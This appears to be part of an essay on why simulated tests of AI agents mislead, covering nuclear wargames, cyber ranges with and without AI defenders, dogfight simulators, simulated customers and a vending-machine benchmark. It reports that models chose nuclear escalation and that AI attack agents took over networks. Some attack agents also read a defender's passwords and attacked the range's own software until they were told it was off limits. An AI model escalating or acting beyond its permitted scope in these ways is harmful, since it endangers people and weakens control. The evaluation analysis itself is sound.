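A single run can refute a claim that something never happens. If a developer claims that its model will never use nuclear weapons first, one simulated crisis in which it does so disproves the claim, at least for that simulator, however rare such crises are. This is the soundest part of the third view, and Payne's results contain a good example. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances and lost to every other model it played. In games with a deadline, it used them in all eight appearances.

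An evaluator who tested only open-ended crises would have thought GPT-5.2 restrained. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time pressure. That advice is useful even if his 95 per cent figure has no meaning outside his game. He admits that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the particular scenarios they came with.

The same figures show why the frequency is so hard to interpret. If a share $w$ of crises have a deadline, GPT-5.2's overall rate of tactical nuclear use in Payne's game is

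$$\tfrac{1}{6}(1-w) + w$$

With a deadline in eight of its 14 games, its overall rate was 64 per cent. If one crisis in ten had a deadline, the rate would be 25 per cent, and if nine in ten did, it would be 92 per cent. Nobody knows what share of real crises have deadlines, and deadlines are only one of many features that vary. The models' ranking also depends on how many games have deadlines. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games and lost all three with a deadline.

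A simulation that finds no failure proves less than one that finds a failure. Claude never reached all-out war in 14 appearances, and Payne writes of its "bright red line". But a model with a 19 per cent chance of starting such a war in each appearance would still avoid it in all 14 about one time in 20, assuming the appearances are independent. Ruling out a rate that high would take many more runs, and the result would apply only to this game.

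Whether a failure would also occur in the real world depends partly on what caused it. Testers can look for the cause by changing one feature at a time, for example by rewording the scenario, removing the goal, adding retaliation or using another referee. A model that launches only when launching carries no penalty is probably responding to the rules, while one that launches under many different rules more likely has a general tendency to do so. Each version needs repeated runs because, as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work, rerunning a crisis prompt can change a model's decision. Even a persistent failure doesn't show what would happen in a real crisis, where a model would probably advise officials who could reject its advice. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

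The third view's claim that the value of a game lies in the players' reasons is harder to defend. People can explain themselves afterwards and answer questions, though not always accurately. A language model's explanation is harder to trust. Panda and Reddie concede that it is difficult to work out why a model acts as it does, and League and Dawson warn that models can misreport their reasoning. Payne made his models write their assessments before they chose, which rules out excuses made up afterwards but does not prove that the assessments determined the choices. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat in the same turn, and the transcript documents this failure well but does not establish its cause.

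Refusing all numbers would also discard useful information. Suppose agent A starts a nuclear war in one of 1,000 runs and agent B in 500 of 1,000, under the same rules. Both can fail, but an official would be foolish to treat them alike. The counts justify investigating B first, and if the gap remains when the rules and scenario change, they are also a reason to prefer A. But they don't show that A has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a real war.

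Someone must still decide whether the agent is safe enough to use. Engineers who build dangerous systems often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Testers could use a wargame to look for situations in which the safety case's claims are false. If one claim is that an advisory agent always offers at least one way to de-escalate, they can search for a crisis in which it offers none. If they find one, the developers have to change the agent, narrow its permitted use or show that the failure depends on something unrealistic in the game. If they find none, how much that supports the claim depends on how widely they searched.

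The argument from rarity is also much weaker outside nuclear war. Attackers often break into computer networks, so a success rate in a cyber range could at least refer to a group of real cases, even though networks and defenders differ widely.

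## What happens to scores when missing limits and opposition are put back

Cyber ranges often contain no defenders, so an attacking agent doesn't need to avoid detection. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on one such range. The range would take people around 20 hours to complete, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The model completed it in three of ten attempts and finished 22 of the 32 steps on average.

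The institute said the result indicates that the model can, on its own, attack at least small and weakly defended company networks once someone has gained access to them. It added that its ranges are easier than real networks in important ways. They have no active defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

Testers had known about this gap for some time. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticised older security tests for representing defensive monitoring poorly and described ranges that would include defensive tools. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends adding active defenders. Leaving them out should make an attacker's score too high, but that alone isn't enough to work out how large the error is, or whether a different model would rank first on a defended network.

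### Running the same test twice

Evaluators can measure how much a constraint matters by running the same agents in the same simulator with and without it, changing nothing else. The constraint's effect on an agent is the agent's score with the constraint minus its score without it. As with the discrepancy, the agents' ranking can change only if this effect differs between them.

Suppose attacker J completes 60 per cent of its attempts on an undefended network and attacker K completes 50 per cent. The evaluators then add a defender who reacts to noise. J is noisy and drops 45 points to 15 per cent, while K is quieter and drops only 15 points to 35 per cent, so J goes from leading by 10 points to trailing by 20. Evaluators who tested only J would have seen its score fall but would not have learned that K now scores higher.

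Both settings need repeated runs because agents perform differently from one attempt to the next. If UK AISI added defenders to its range and Mythos Preview's successes fell from three in ten attempts to none in ten, the drop would not be decisive evidence that the defenders made a difference. Even if they made none, chance alone would put all three successes in the undefended ten about one time in ten.

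Evaluators also have to decide whether to let the agent adapt to the restored constraint. An agent trained in a simulator without the constraint may do badly when the constraint first appears, then recover after more training. Testing the unchanged agent shows how it would do if deployed now. To find out how much the constraint limits agents in general, the developers would have to retrain the agent with the constraint in place and test it again.

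### Attackers with and without a defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 attack four practice networks. It attacked each network first with no defender, then again while another AI agent tightened security, watched for intrusions and responded to them. The defender used either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers.

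On the networks of 6 and 30 computers, the attacker had an hour to collect flags, which are markers hidden on the target computers. On the other two networks, the researchers set no time limit and counted how many computers the attacker gained full control of.

| Network and defence | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 computers, one defended | 6 of 6 flags | 4 | 4 |
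| 6 computers, all defended | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| 30 computers, one defended | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 | 18 to 20 |
| 30 computers, all defended | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Technology company | 11 of 13 computers | 6 | 11 |
| Health provider and government agency | 16 computers | 0 | 0 |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise this as the attacker's success falling to between 0 and 55 per cent. That range leaves out the weaker defences in the table. With only one computer defended, the attacker still took 60 to 70 per cent of the flags on the 30-computer network, and alias2-mini did not reduce the number of computers lost at the technology company. They also write in the introduction that the attacker's success on the 30-computer network fell from 100 per cent to zero, but without a defender it had captured only 20 of the 30 flags there.

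The scores on the 30-computer network were zero because the defenders blocked incoming traffic so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. A real company could rarely do this, because its customers and staff need the servers. The scoring counted only flags, so shutting everyone out carried no penalty for the defenders. The researchers had added the missing opponent without limiting what it could do, which is similar to giving Red unlimited missiles. For a guarded network, the undefended score was probably too high, and the score of zero may well be too low.

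A third set of runs could settle how much this matters. Everything would stay the same, except that the defender would fail if ordinary users could no longer reach the servers. If the attacker still captured no flags, the defence would be much more impressive.

The runs with one defended computer show more about how an attacker responds. On the six-computer network, the defender secured one web server, but the attacker went in through another with the same weakness and still took four flags. On the 30-computer network, defending one of the database computers made no difference, because the attacker never reached the databases even when nobody was defending them. Leaving that defender out of the simulator would do no harm when testing this attacker, but an attacker that found the way to the databases would encounter the defender.

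The paper reports a 33 per cent success rate for that same database defender because the attacker missed 10 of the 30 flags. But the attacker also missed 10 with no defender, so the defender's effect was zero. In another run with one computer defended, the attacker took 21 flags, one more than with no defence. The extra flag is probably due to chance, so differences of one or two flags in this table mean little.

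### Time limits and unlucky runs

On the technology company's network, the attacker took 11 computers without a defender and six when Opus 4.6 defended, a fall of 45 per cent. But the researchers ran two undefended sessions and used the attacker's better one for this comparison. In the other, some workstations crashed and the attacker took only six computers, the same as in the defended session. With so few sessions, the difference could come from the defender, the crashes or luck.

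Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also report that the defender tripled the time the attacker needed, from about 4 hours to about 12. Those figures cover whole sessions. They report that the attacker stole the network's passwords about four and a half hours into the defended session, so the defender may have delayed that decisive step by much less than the tripling suggests.

A defender can also help an attacker by accident. Here, the defending agent changed the passwords of the company's users but left the factory password on the monitoring system. That system had recorded the commands that set the new passwords, and the attacker read the passwords there. Tests on an undefended range cannot reveal such mistakes, because there is no defender to make them.

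Unequal time is an even bigger problem for the comparison on the last network. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take all its targets. The defended sessions lasted less than seven hours with Opus 4.6 and less than five with alias2-mini, and the researchers stopped both when the attacker was making no progress. In the first undefended session, which lasted just over four hours, the attacker took only three computers. Over similar lengths of time, the count therefore falls from about three to zero, not from 16 to zero. The 16 also includes machines outside the 15 that the researchers had listed at the start.

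In the alias2-mini session on this network, the attacker got nowhere even though the defender put its blocking rules on its own computer instead of on the network's firewalls and watched the wrong part of the network. The researchers attribute this to protections that were already in place, such as strong passwords. The undefended sessions had the same protections, and the attacker eventually got past them. A score of zero after a few hours is therefore weak evidence that a defender had any effect. The stronger evidence for Opus 4.6 is the session record, which shows that the model detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later.

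The defenders also had a full description of the network and its administrator passwords, and on the two networks without flags they started half an hour before the attacker. Real defenders know their own network too, but they rarely know that an attack will start in 30 minutes. The attacker was noisy despite being instructed to be stealthy, so Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say the results probably overstate how well the defenders detect attacks.

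Putting an opponent into a simulator can also create new faults. In one early session, both agents used the same management computer. The attacker found the defender's instructions there, including passwords, and used them to get round the defences. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. Attackers that could not reach their targets also attacked the software that ran the range, until the researchers told them it was off limits. A score from either situation would have reflected how the researchers had built the range more than how secure the simulated company was.

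Some of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and others work for the company that provided the two networks without flags. These jobs give them an interest in showing that small defending models work and that ranges need defenders, although they report alias2-mini's failures in detail.

### Whether the order of attackers changes

We cannot tell from the experiment whether a defender changes how attacking models rank, because only Opus 4.6 attacked the defended networks. The researchers chose it because no other model they had could keep up a long attack. Alias2-mini captured no flags on the undefended networks of 6 and 30 computers, so adding a defender could not have lowered its flag count.

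Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose adding defenders partly because strong models now do so well on undefended ranges that the tests can no longer distinguish between them. They argue that the test stays difficult if defenders improve along with attackers. But if every attacker scores zero, the test can't distinguish between them either. To compare attackers, evaluators would need a defence that stops some attacks and lets others through.

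The results include a small comparison of defenders. On the networks of 6 and 30 computers, Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini tied in seven of eight set-ups, and four of those ties were at zero. On the technology company's network, Opus 4.6 lost six computers and alias2-mini lost 11. Someone who had tested the two models only on the networks with flags might have chosen the smaller model, expecting no difference.

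In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six AI systems as attackers on eight practice networks, some of which contained antivirus software, decoy services or a simulated defender that reacts to failed logins and noisy scans. The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, completed an average of 31.7 per cent of the tasks over three attempts. The runner-up, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 15.0 per cent.

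These scores are low, but it is unclear how much the defences lowered them, because the researchers did not run the same networks with the defences switched off. The networks were also difficult in other ways. Of their 156 computers, 113 were not part of any attack route, and the agents wasted many steps on computers with no weakness they could use. Comparing the defended networks with the other networks would not isolate the effect of the defences either, because they also differ in size and layout.

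The agents' behaviour suggests that an active defender would matter. They repeatedly set off the decoys and left warnings in the logs, which doesn't hinder an attacker if nobody reads the logs. But when antivirus software deleted a malicious file, some agents altered the file and quickly regained access. An evaluator who added only antivirus software might therefore see a smaller effect than one who added someone to read the logs.

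The results also give reason not to read too much into a change in ranking. Opus 4.7 tied for fourth place on a single attempt, with 12.2 per cent, but came second when scores were averaged over three attempts. The percentages fit a total of 41 tasks, so each task is worth about 2.4 points, and one or two lucky successes can move a model several places. If Liu and colleagues had run one attempt without defences and another with them, most of the table could easily have changed order by chance alone, with only GPT-5.5's lead large enough to hold.

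### A wargame that models supply

Supply is a harder constraint to switch on and off because there are many ways to model it. In *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times*, Chretien (2026), a retired US Army officer who developed wargames for the Army War College, describes turning his board game, *Sinews of War*, into a computer simulation. In the game, an attack can succeed on the battlefield and still fail because the army cannot feed or reinforce the troops who made it.

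The game limits how much each supply depot can handle and tracks the fuel and ammunition each side uses. It also models the length and exposure of supply routes, the replacement of casualties, the order in which forces arrive, and the effects of terrain, weather and damaged communications. Chretien ran 1,000 campaigns between two invented sides, Natoa and Marada. Natoa has the more robust supply system, while Marada moves more aggressively but depends on more fragile routes.

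Chretien reports that the way each side organised its supply mattered greatly. He was testing whether the game's rules produced believable results, and does not claim to predict a real war. A difference between the two sides' win rates would not show what supply alone contributed, because Natoa also recovers its personnel better and deploys its forces in a more careful order. Another 1,000 campaigns with the supply limits removed and both sides otherwise unchanged could show this. With that many runs, chance would move the difference between a side's win rates with and without the limits by only about four percentage points either way.

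Even this test would depend on how well the rules represent supply. Chretien's first version measured the straight-line distance from a depot to a unit, although real convoys have to go round mountains. Vershinin's truck calculations for the Russian army imply that a unit 45 miles away in a straight line but 90 miles by road would receive a third less supply than such a model assumes. The supply limits in that version were too weak, so removing them would have changed the results too little, and the evaluators might have concluded that they could safely leave supply out.

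Chretien says he learned more from absurd results than from the final win rates. He looked for behaviour that seemed implausible, traced it to a rule, changed the rule and ran the campaigns again. He found "ghost trucks" and stalemates that the rules had created by accident, as well as decisions that looked irrational until he saw which shortage had caused them. Correcting those decisions would have removed the effect the game was meant to show.

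### Dogfights in a simulator and in the air

In an older example from air combat, the simulation left out limits on the agent. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. AI agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against each other at close range, using only guns. The winning agent, built by a small company, Heron Systems, then fought an experienced US Air Force pilot in the simulator and won all five fights.

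The simulator gave the agent its opponent's exact position and movement. In a real aircraft, an agent would have to estimate these from sensors that can be wrong or lose the target. The agent also didn't have to follow the safety rules that pilots follow in training. It often flew almost straight at the other aircraft and fired as they closed, which the rules forbid because the aircraft could collide.

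The organisers could have run a simple test by repeating the tournament twice, once with errors added to the agent's information about its opponent and once with any agent that fired head-on disqualified. A ban on head-on attacks would probably have hurt Heron's agent more than rivals that relied on them less, so it might have changed the order as well as the scores. The agent's five wins don't show how it would have done under either condition.

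The safety rules less clearly belong in the simulator, because they apply in peacetime training and a pilot in a war might accept the risk of a head-on attack. Leaving the rules out makes the score too high for choosing an agent for practice flights with human pilots, but enforcing every training rule could make it too low as a prediction of combat. Imperfect sensors limit the agent in both cases.

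DARPA and the Air Force later moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that an AI agent can fly with safety pilots in the cockpit. Agents first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it in practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. This time the agents had to follow the safety rules. DARPA reported that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, which gives some idea of how much work remained after the simulator.

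The flights showed that AI agents could manoeuvre safely at close range against a human pilot, but DARPA did not say who won. Even if it had, comparing that result with the five simulated wins would not have measured the gap between simulation and real flight, because the agents, the rules and the aircraft had all changed.

### Choosing between the settings

Running a test with and without a constraint can show that the score depends on it, but not which setting is closer to the real world. On the six-computer network, the attacker took every flag when there was no defender and none when agents defended every computer. A real company's security staff are probably somewhere in between, since they sometimes miss an alarm and can't cut off every user. The two results show how much the defence matters, but the range from none to all is too wide to give officials an estimate of the true figure.

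Real outcomes can show whether putting back a missing limit improves a simulator. Kadian and colleagues ran the same agents in their robot simulator and on a real robot, so they could tell that the simulator was better with sliding switched off.

Testing one constraint at a time can also give a misleading result. Suppose evaluators start with an undefended network and add a rule that ordinary users must always be able to reach the servers. The attacker's score doesn't change because nobody was blocking the servers, so the evaluators might discard the rule as unimportant. With a defender present, the same rule could determine whether the attacker gets in. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten on-or-off constraints give 1,024 simulators.

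Evaluators can still use the tests to decide which real data to collect first. If a defender's reaction time changes an attacker's score by 50 points and the number of decoys changes it by two, it makes sense to find out how quickly real security teams react before counting real decoys. Records of actual break-ins might include those reaction times, even though nobody collected the records to test an AI agent.

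## Whether simulated people behave like real ones

A simulated customer is easy to replace with a real person, unlike a simulated enemy in a wargame. The person follows the instructions written for the language model that plays the customer and writes to the same agent, and the same program scores the result. Researchers have made this comparison for shoppers, airline passengers and patients.

### The same tasks with people and with models

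Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in τ-bench, the test of customer-service agents that Caban examined. Its 165 tasks concern an online shop and an airline. Three people played the customer in each task, giving 495 conversations, and 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

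The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated them, up to 77.8 per cent of the time. Chance could shift the human figure by only about four points either way, so it can't explain this 14-point gap. However, the gap is the largest among many simulators and isn't typical.

The simulated customers wrote differently. The table compares people with GPT-4o, using word lists and simple rules to classify each message.

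| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, a real person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later could not say which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three turns. In an airline task where the agent had found the wrong booking, the person only repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and asked for help.

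GPT-5.1 also rated agents more favourably than people did. After each conversation, participants filled in a survey about the agent, and GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey for the same conversations. Its ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher by more than half the length of the scale, and its overall ratings were higher by 18 per cent of the scale. However, it was slightly stricter than participants about whether the task had succeeded.

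The participants often disagreed with τ-bench's scoring program too. They rated as successes 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and rated as failures or only partial successes 33 per cent of those it marked as passes. Combined with the pass rate, these figures imply disagreement over nearly half the conversations, although in some of them the agent may have been right to refuse the request. Even a simulator that reproduced the 63.6 per cent pass rate exactly would be predicting the program's scores, which can differ from customers' judgements.

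The human figure also has weaknesses. The participants were paid to play a part, and the researchers kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that they had played it well enough. An airline's real customers include careless ones, so the gap between simulated and real customers could be larger than the study found.

### Errors in both directions

The choice of simulator alone can change an agent's score by several points. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0 per cent of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of the difference may be because the newer model had seen the tasks in training. Whatever the cause, the difference of about nine points is larger than the seven-point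 gap between agents A and B in the shop example, so scores from tests with different simulated customers are not comparable.

Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with a simulated customer and sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty, from no successes to five. They then gave three tasks from each level, 18 in all, to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated success rate over these 18 tasks was 50 per cent by design. With the American participants it was 45.2 per cent, which looks like a modest error.

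The average hides much larger errors at particular levels. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of people. On those where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time in simulation, it managed only 39.0 per cent. To stop such errors from cancelling, the researchers averaged their sizes:

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_i w_i\,\lvert R_i-S_i\rvert$$

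$S_i$ and $R_i$ are the success rates with simulated and real people at level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level. The result for Americans was 15.1 points.

Some of this error may come from the way the researchers formed the levels. An agent that completes a task one time in five will still fail all five runs about a third of the time, so the lowest level probably includes some tasks that the agent failed by chance. The agent would do better on those tasks in a second set of runs, whether the customer was simulated or real. Running the simulator again on the same 18 tasks and comparing the results from real people with the new simulated results would remove this effect.

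The simulator also represented some groups better than others.

| American participants | Success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Black speakers of African American English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The simulated success rate of 50 per cent was almost exactly right on average for speakers of Standard American English, but more than ten points too high for speakers of African American English. It was almost 17 points too high for those aged 55 and over, with whom the agent succeeded only 33.4 per cent of the time. That group had just 22 members, so its figure is uncertain by at least ten points. The difference between the two dialect groups persisted after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

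A simulator can also mislead developers about what to fix. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5 per cent of those with people. With people, the customer was usually at fault, often because they misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. Some of those mistakes come from role-playing. A participant can misread which lamp the imaginary customer wants, whereas real customers usually know what they want. These mistakes may make the success rate with paid participants too low, even if participants are more diligent than real customers in other ways.

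### Patients who leave things out

The gap can be much wider when the person has to describe a problem and then act on the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used their usual methods, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

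The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average when the researchers gave them the full description. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases. They did worse than the control group at this, and no better at choosing what to do.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of the conversations, partly because people had not told them enough. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with a message that left out important details, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Even when the model had named the right condition, many participants did not include it in their final answer.

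Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with language models in place of the participants. The medical models scored better with these simulated patients than with people. The simulated results also varied less realistically and correlated only weakly with the human ones. A developer who relied on them would have had little warning that the medical models would fail to help people. The study tested only three medical models, so it can't be used to judge how well simulated patients would rank a larger group. The human participants were also imagining an illness, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or less clearly.

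### Sounding like a customer and deciding like one

In all these studies, the researchers gave people a goal. A participant told to exchange a lamp can be curt or confused, but has no reason to lose interest in the lamp. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) therefore distinguishes two ways a simulated customer can be realistic. Communicative fidelity means writing like a real customer, with similar length, tone and politeness. Decision fidelity means becoming interested, hesitating, resisting and giving up when a real customer would.

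Chen argues that decision fidelity, or how closely simulated customers' choices match those of real ones, determines whether a test of a sales agent carries over to real customers. The score counts what customers do, so a simulated shopper who always stays to the end will make the agent look too good, even if they write in fragments as real shoppers do. A long-winded simulated shopper could still give the right sales figure if they leave when a real one would. Writing style can also affect the result, since a customer who writes in fragments may leave out an order number and cause the agent to fail.

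Zhou and colleagues found that a simulated customer can behave more like a person and still give less accurate success rates. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched people in style, information given, requests for clarification and reactions to errors. GPT-5.1 averaged 72 across the four scores and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 53. But GPT-5.1's success rates were less accurate, with a calibration error of 17.2 points, compared with 8.6 for Gemini.

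To study real decisions, Chen used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a partner for an adult child. In 793 cases the customer paid. The main test used 374 conversations. At three points in each, Chen gave a language model the customer's profile and the real conversation so far and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model then placed both the real message and the simulated one on a scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding to buy (4). The difference between the two is

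$$D=\text{stage of simulated message}-\text{stage of real message}$$

For customers who eventually paid, $D$ averaged 0.09, so the simulator was almost right. For those who did not, it averaged 0.40.

| | Real messages | Simulated messages |
|---|---|---|
| Non-buyers resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Non-buyers considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Non-buyers deciding to buy | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Buyers resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
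| Buyers considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

The simulator replaced refusals with questions about the price, but it did not invent purchases. Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked "How much?"

Simulated buyers differ from real ones more than the claim of an almost exact match suggests. Their average difference of 0.09 combines scores that were too high early and halfway through the conversation (by 0.20 and 0.28) with one that was too low near the end (by 0.20). Simulated buyers also seemed more thoughtful than real ones, by about 13 percentage points.

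The simulator's error depends on what the agent has just done, which is the error's most important feature for comparing agents. After a sales pitch, real customers were considering the offer in 45.3 per cent of cases and simulated ones in 75.2 per cent. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5 and 4.7 per cent. The simulator would therefore overrate an agent that pitches constantly far more than one that asks questions, and could rank the pushy agent first when real customers would not. Chen did not compare rival agents, so this reversal is a prediction. An agent trained against the simulated customers would presumably also learn to pitch too often.

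The study measures customers' reluctance better than it measures their leaving. Each comparison needs a real message, so the study leaves out the moment when a customer stopped replying. It also covers only one service in one language, and no person checked the stages that the language model assigned. When Chen repeated the test with another company's model assigning the stages, the gap between buyers and non-buyers was slightly larger.

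### Telling the simulator to behave differently

If simulated customers are too polite and patient, the easiest fix is to tell them not to be. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a new prompt for GPT-5-mini. They told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration when the agent made mistakes. They tested the prompt on 50 tasks.

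The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent for people on the same tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the 6 per cent for people, and frustration did not increase. An overall index of similarity to people, which also covers success rates and ratings, fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. This shows that making a simulator's politeness more realistic can make its success rates less accurate, though the researchers call the experiment small and initial, and a different prompt might work better.

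A correction can also reduce the error for one group and increase it for another. When Seshadri and colleagues told simulated customers to use fewer polite phrases, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American English and rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points and increased it for Kenyans by 8.6. These changes are uncertain because they come from five runs of each of 18 tasks, and telling the simulated customers to be less polite was enough by itself to move 11 of the tasks to a different level of difficulty.

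Chen tested a new prompt, which said that real parents are not always interested and that the simulated parent could stall, be impatient or not answer. Averaged over all customers, the simulator's excess interest disappeared, with $D$ going from 0.24 to −0.04. But the gap between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. The simulator was still too interested when playing non-buyers ($D$ = 0.10) and had become too reluctant when playing buyers ($D$ = −0.19). Chen concludes that it learned to act uninterested without learning which customers should be.

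That conclusion may be too harsh, because the simulator has no information about how the conversation will end. Suppose 100 customers have had identical conversations so far. Fifty will now say they are busy and leave, and fifty will ask the price and buy. Because the conversations are identical, the best possible simulator would write each reply half the time. Those replies score 0 and 3 on Chen's scale, so the simulator would average 1.5. Its replies would seem 1.5 points too interested for the customers who leave and 1.5 points too reluctant for those who buy, even though they match the 100 customers overall.

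Giving simulated customers permission to walk away produced errors in exactly these directions. Some of the remaining gap may therefore be impossible to remove, and the repair may have worked better than Chen thinks. Asking people to read the same unfinished conversations and guess who paid could test this. If they guessed well, the conversations contained clues that the simulator failed to use. The excess interest under the original prompt is a real fault either way, because a perfect simulator would match customers on average. Under that prompt, 75 per cent of simulated customers considered the offer after a pitch, compared with 45 per cent of real ones.

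An average error close to zero does not make the new prompt safe for testing agents, because the simulator could be too reluctant after a question and too keen after a pitch, and the two errors would cancel. Chen reports reactions to each sales tactic only for the original prompt, so it is unclear whether giving the simulator permission to walk away also corrected its response to pitches.

### Training a model to be a customer

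Chen suspects that prompts fall short because developers train language models to be helpful, and these models have seen few examples of people losing interest. More capable models do not reliably solve this. In Zhou and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 on the overall similarity index, below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

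In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) reported that better assistants are worse at simulating users. They trained models specifically to write the user's side of a conversation. According to Li and colleagues, the training data came from 384,000 existing conversations with the roles reversed. When the trained models played the user in coding and mathematics conversations, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 74.6 to 57.4 per cent.

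Naous and colleagues take the agent's lower score as a sign that their simulated users are more realistic. The lower score alone would not show this, because an agent also fails more often when a simulated user is confused or forgets what to ask for. However, they also report that their models resemble human users more closely than prompted assistants do.

Zhou and colleagues' results give reason to worry about that. The released model, UserLM-8B, was one of their 31 simulators and scored 62.0 for overall similarity, below many ordinary assistants. It put nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details in each message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. But it reacted to errors more like a person than most of the other simulators did. The agent succeeded less often with it than with people, and the same was true of the three other specialised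 models in the test. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to realism.

This was a hard test for UserLM-8B, a small model, because τ-bench requires the customer to follow a detailed script. A fairer test of the idea would be to train a model on some of a company's customer conversations and compare it with other customers of the same company. Zhou and colleagues leave that to future work. Chen suggests training on the records of people who did not buy, or adding a separate model to control how willing the simulated customer is.

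A company needs a way to tell whether any repair worked. In the Hindustan Times opinion piece *When AI plays the customer*, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam proposes checking three things against real records: whether simulated customers write and give up like real ones, whether they respond to the agent's actions in the same way, and whether tests with them pick the same winner between two versions of an agent. Like supporters of the permissive view, Tallam thinks a simulator that passes only the last check can still help a company choose between versions. The records would have to include unanswered messages and dropped calls, which Chen's comparisons leave out.

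### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

In some tests, an agent must deal with customers and suppliers for months. Backlund and Petersson (2025), of Andon Labs, built one called *Vending-Bench*, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets the prices. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, while a formula simulates the customers by calculating sales from factors such as price, weather and day of the week. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most of its runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong.

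In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's account, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that the shop lost money. The customers, mostly Anthropic employees, could message the agent, and they talked it into discounts and even free goods. After one customer asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal objects too, and the agent sold some of these objects for less than it had paid. *Vending-Bench* models customers with a demand formula, so it did not test how the agent would respond to requests for discounts or unusual products.

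The real shop revealed less about suppliers, because Andon Labs' staff secretly played the wholesaler. But Andon Labs later used its experience with real machines to design *Vending-Bench 2*, released in November 2025. In this simulation, some suppliers overcharge or try to trick the agent, deliveries arrive late, suppliers go out of business and unhappy customers demand refunds.

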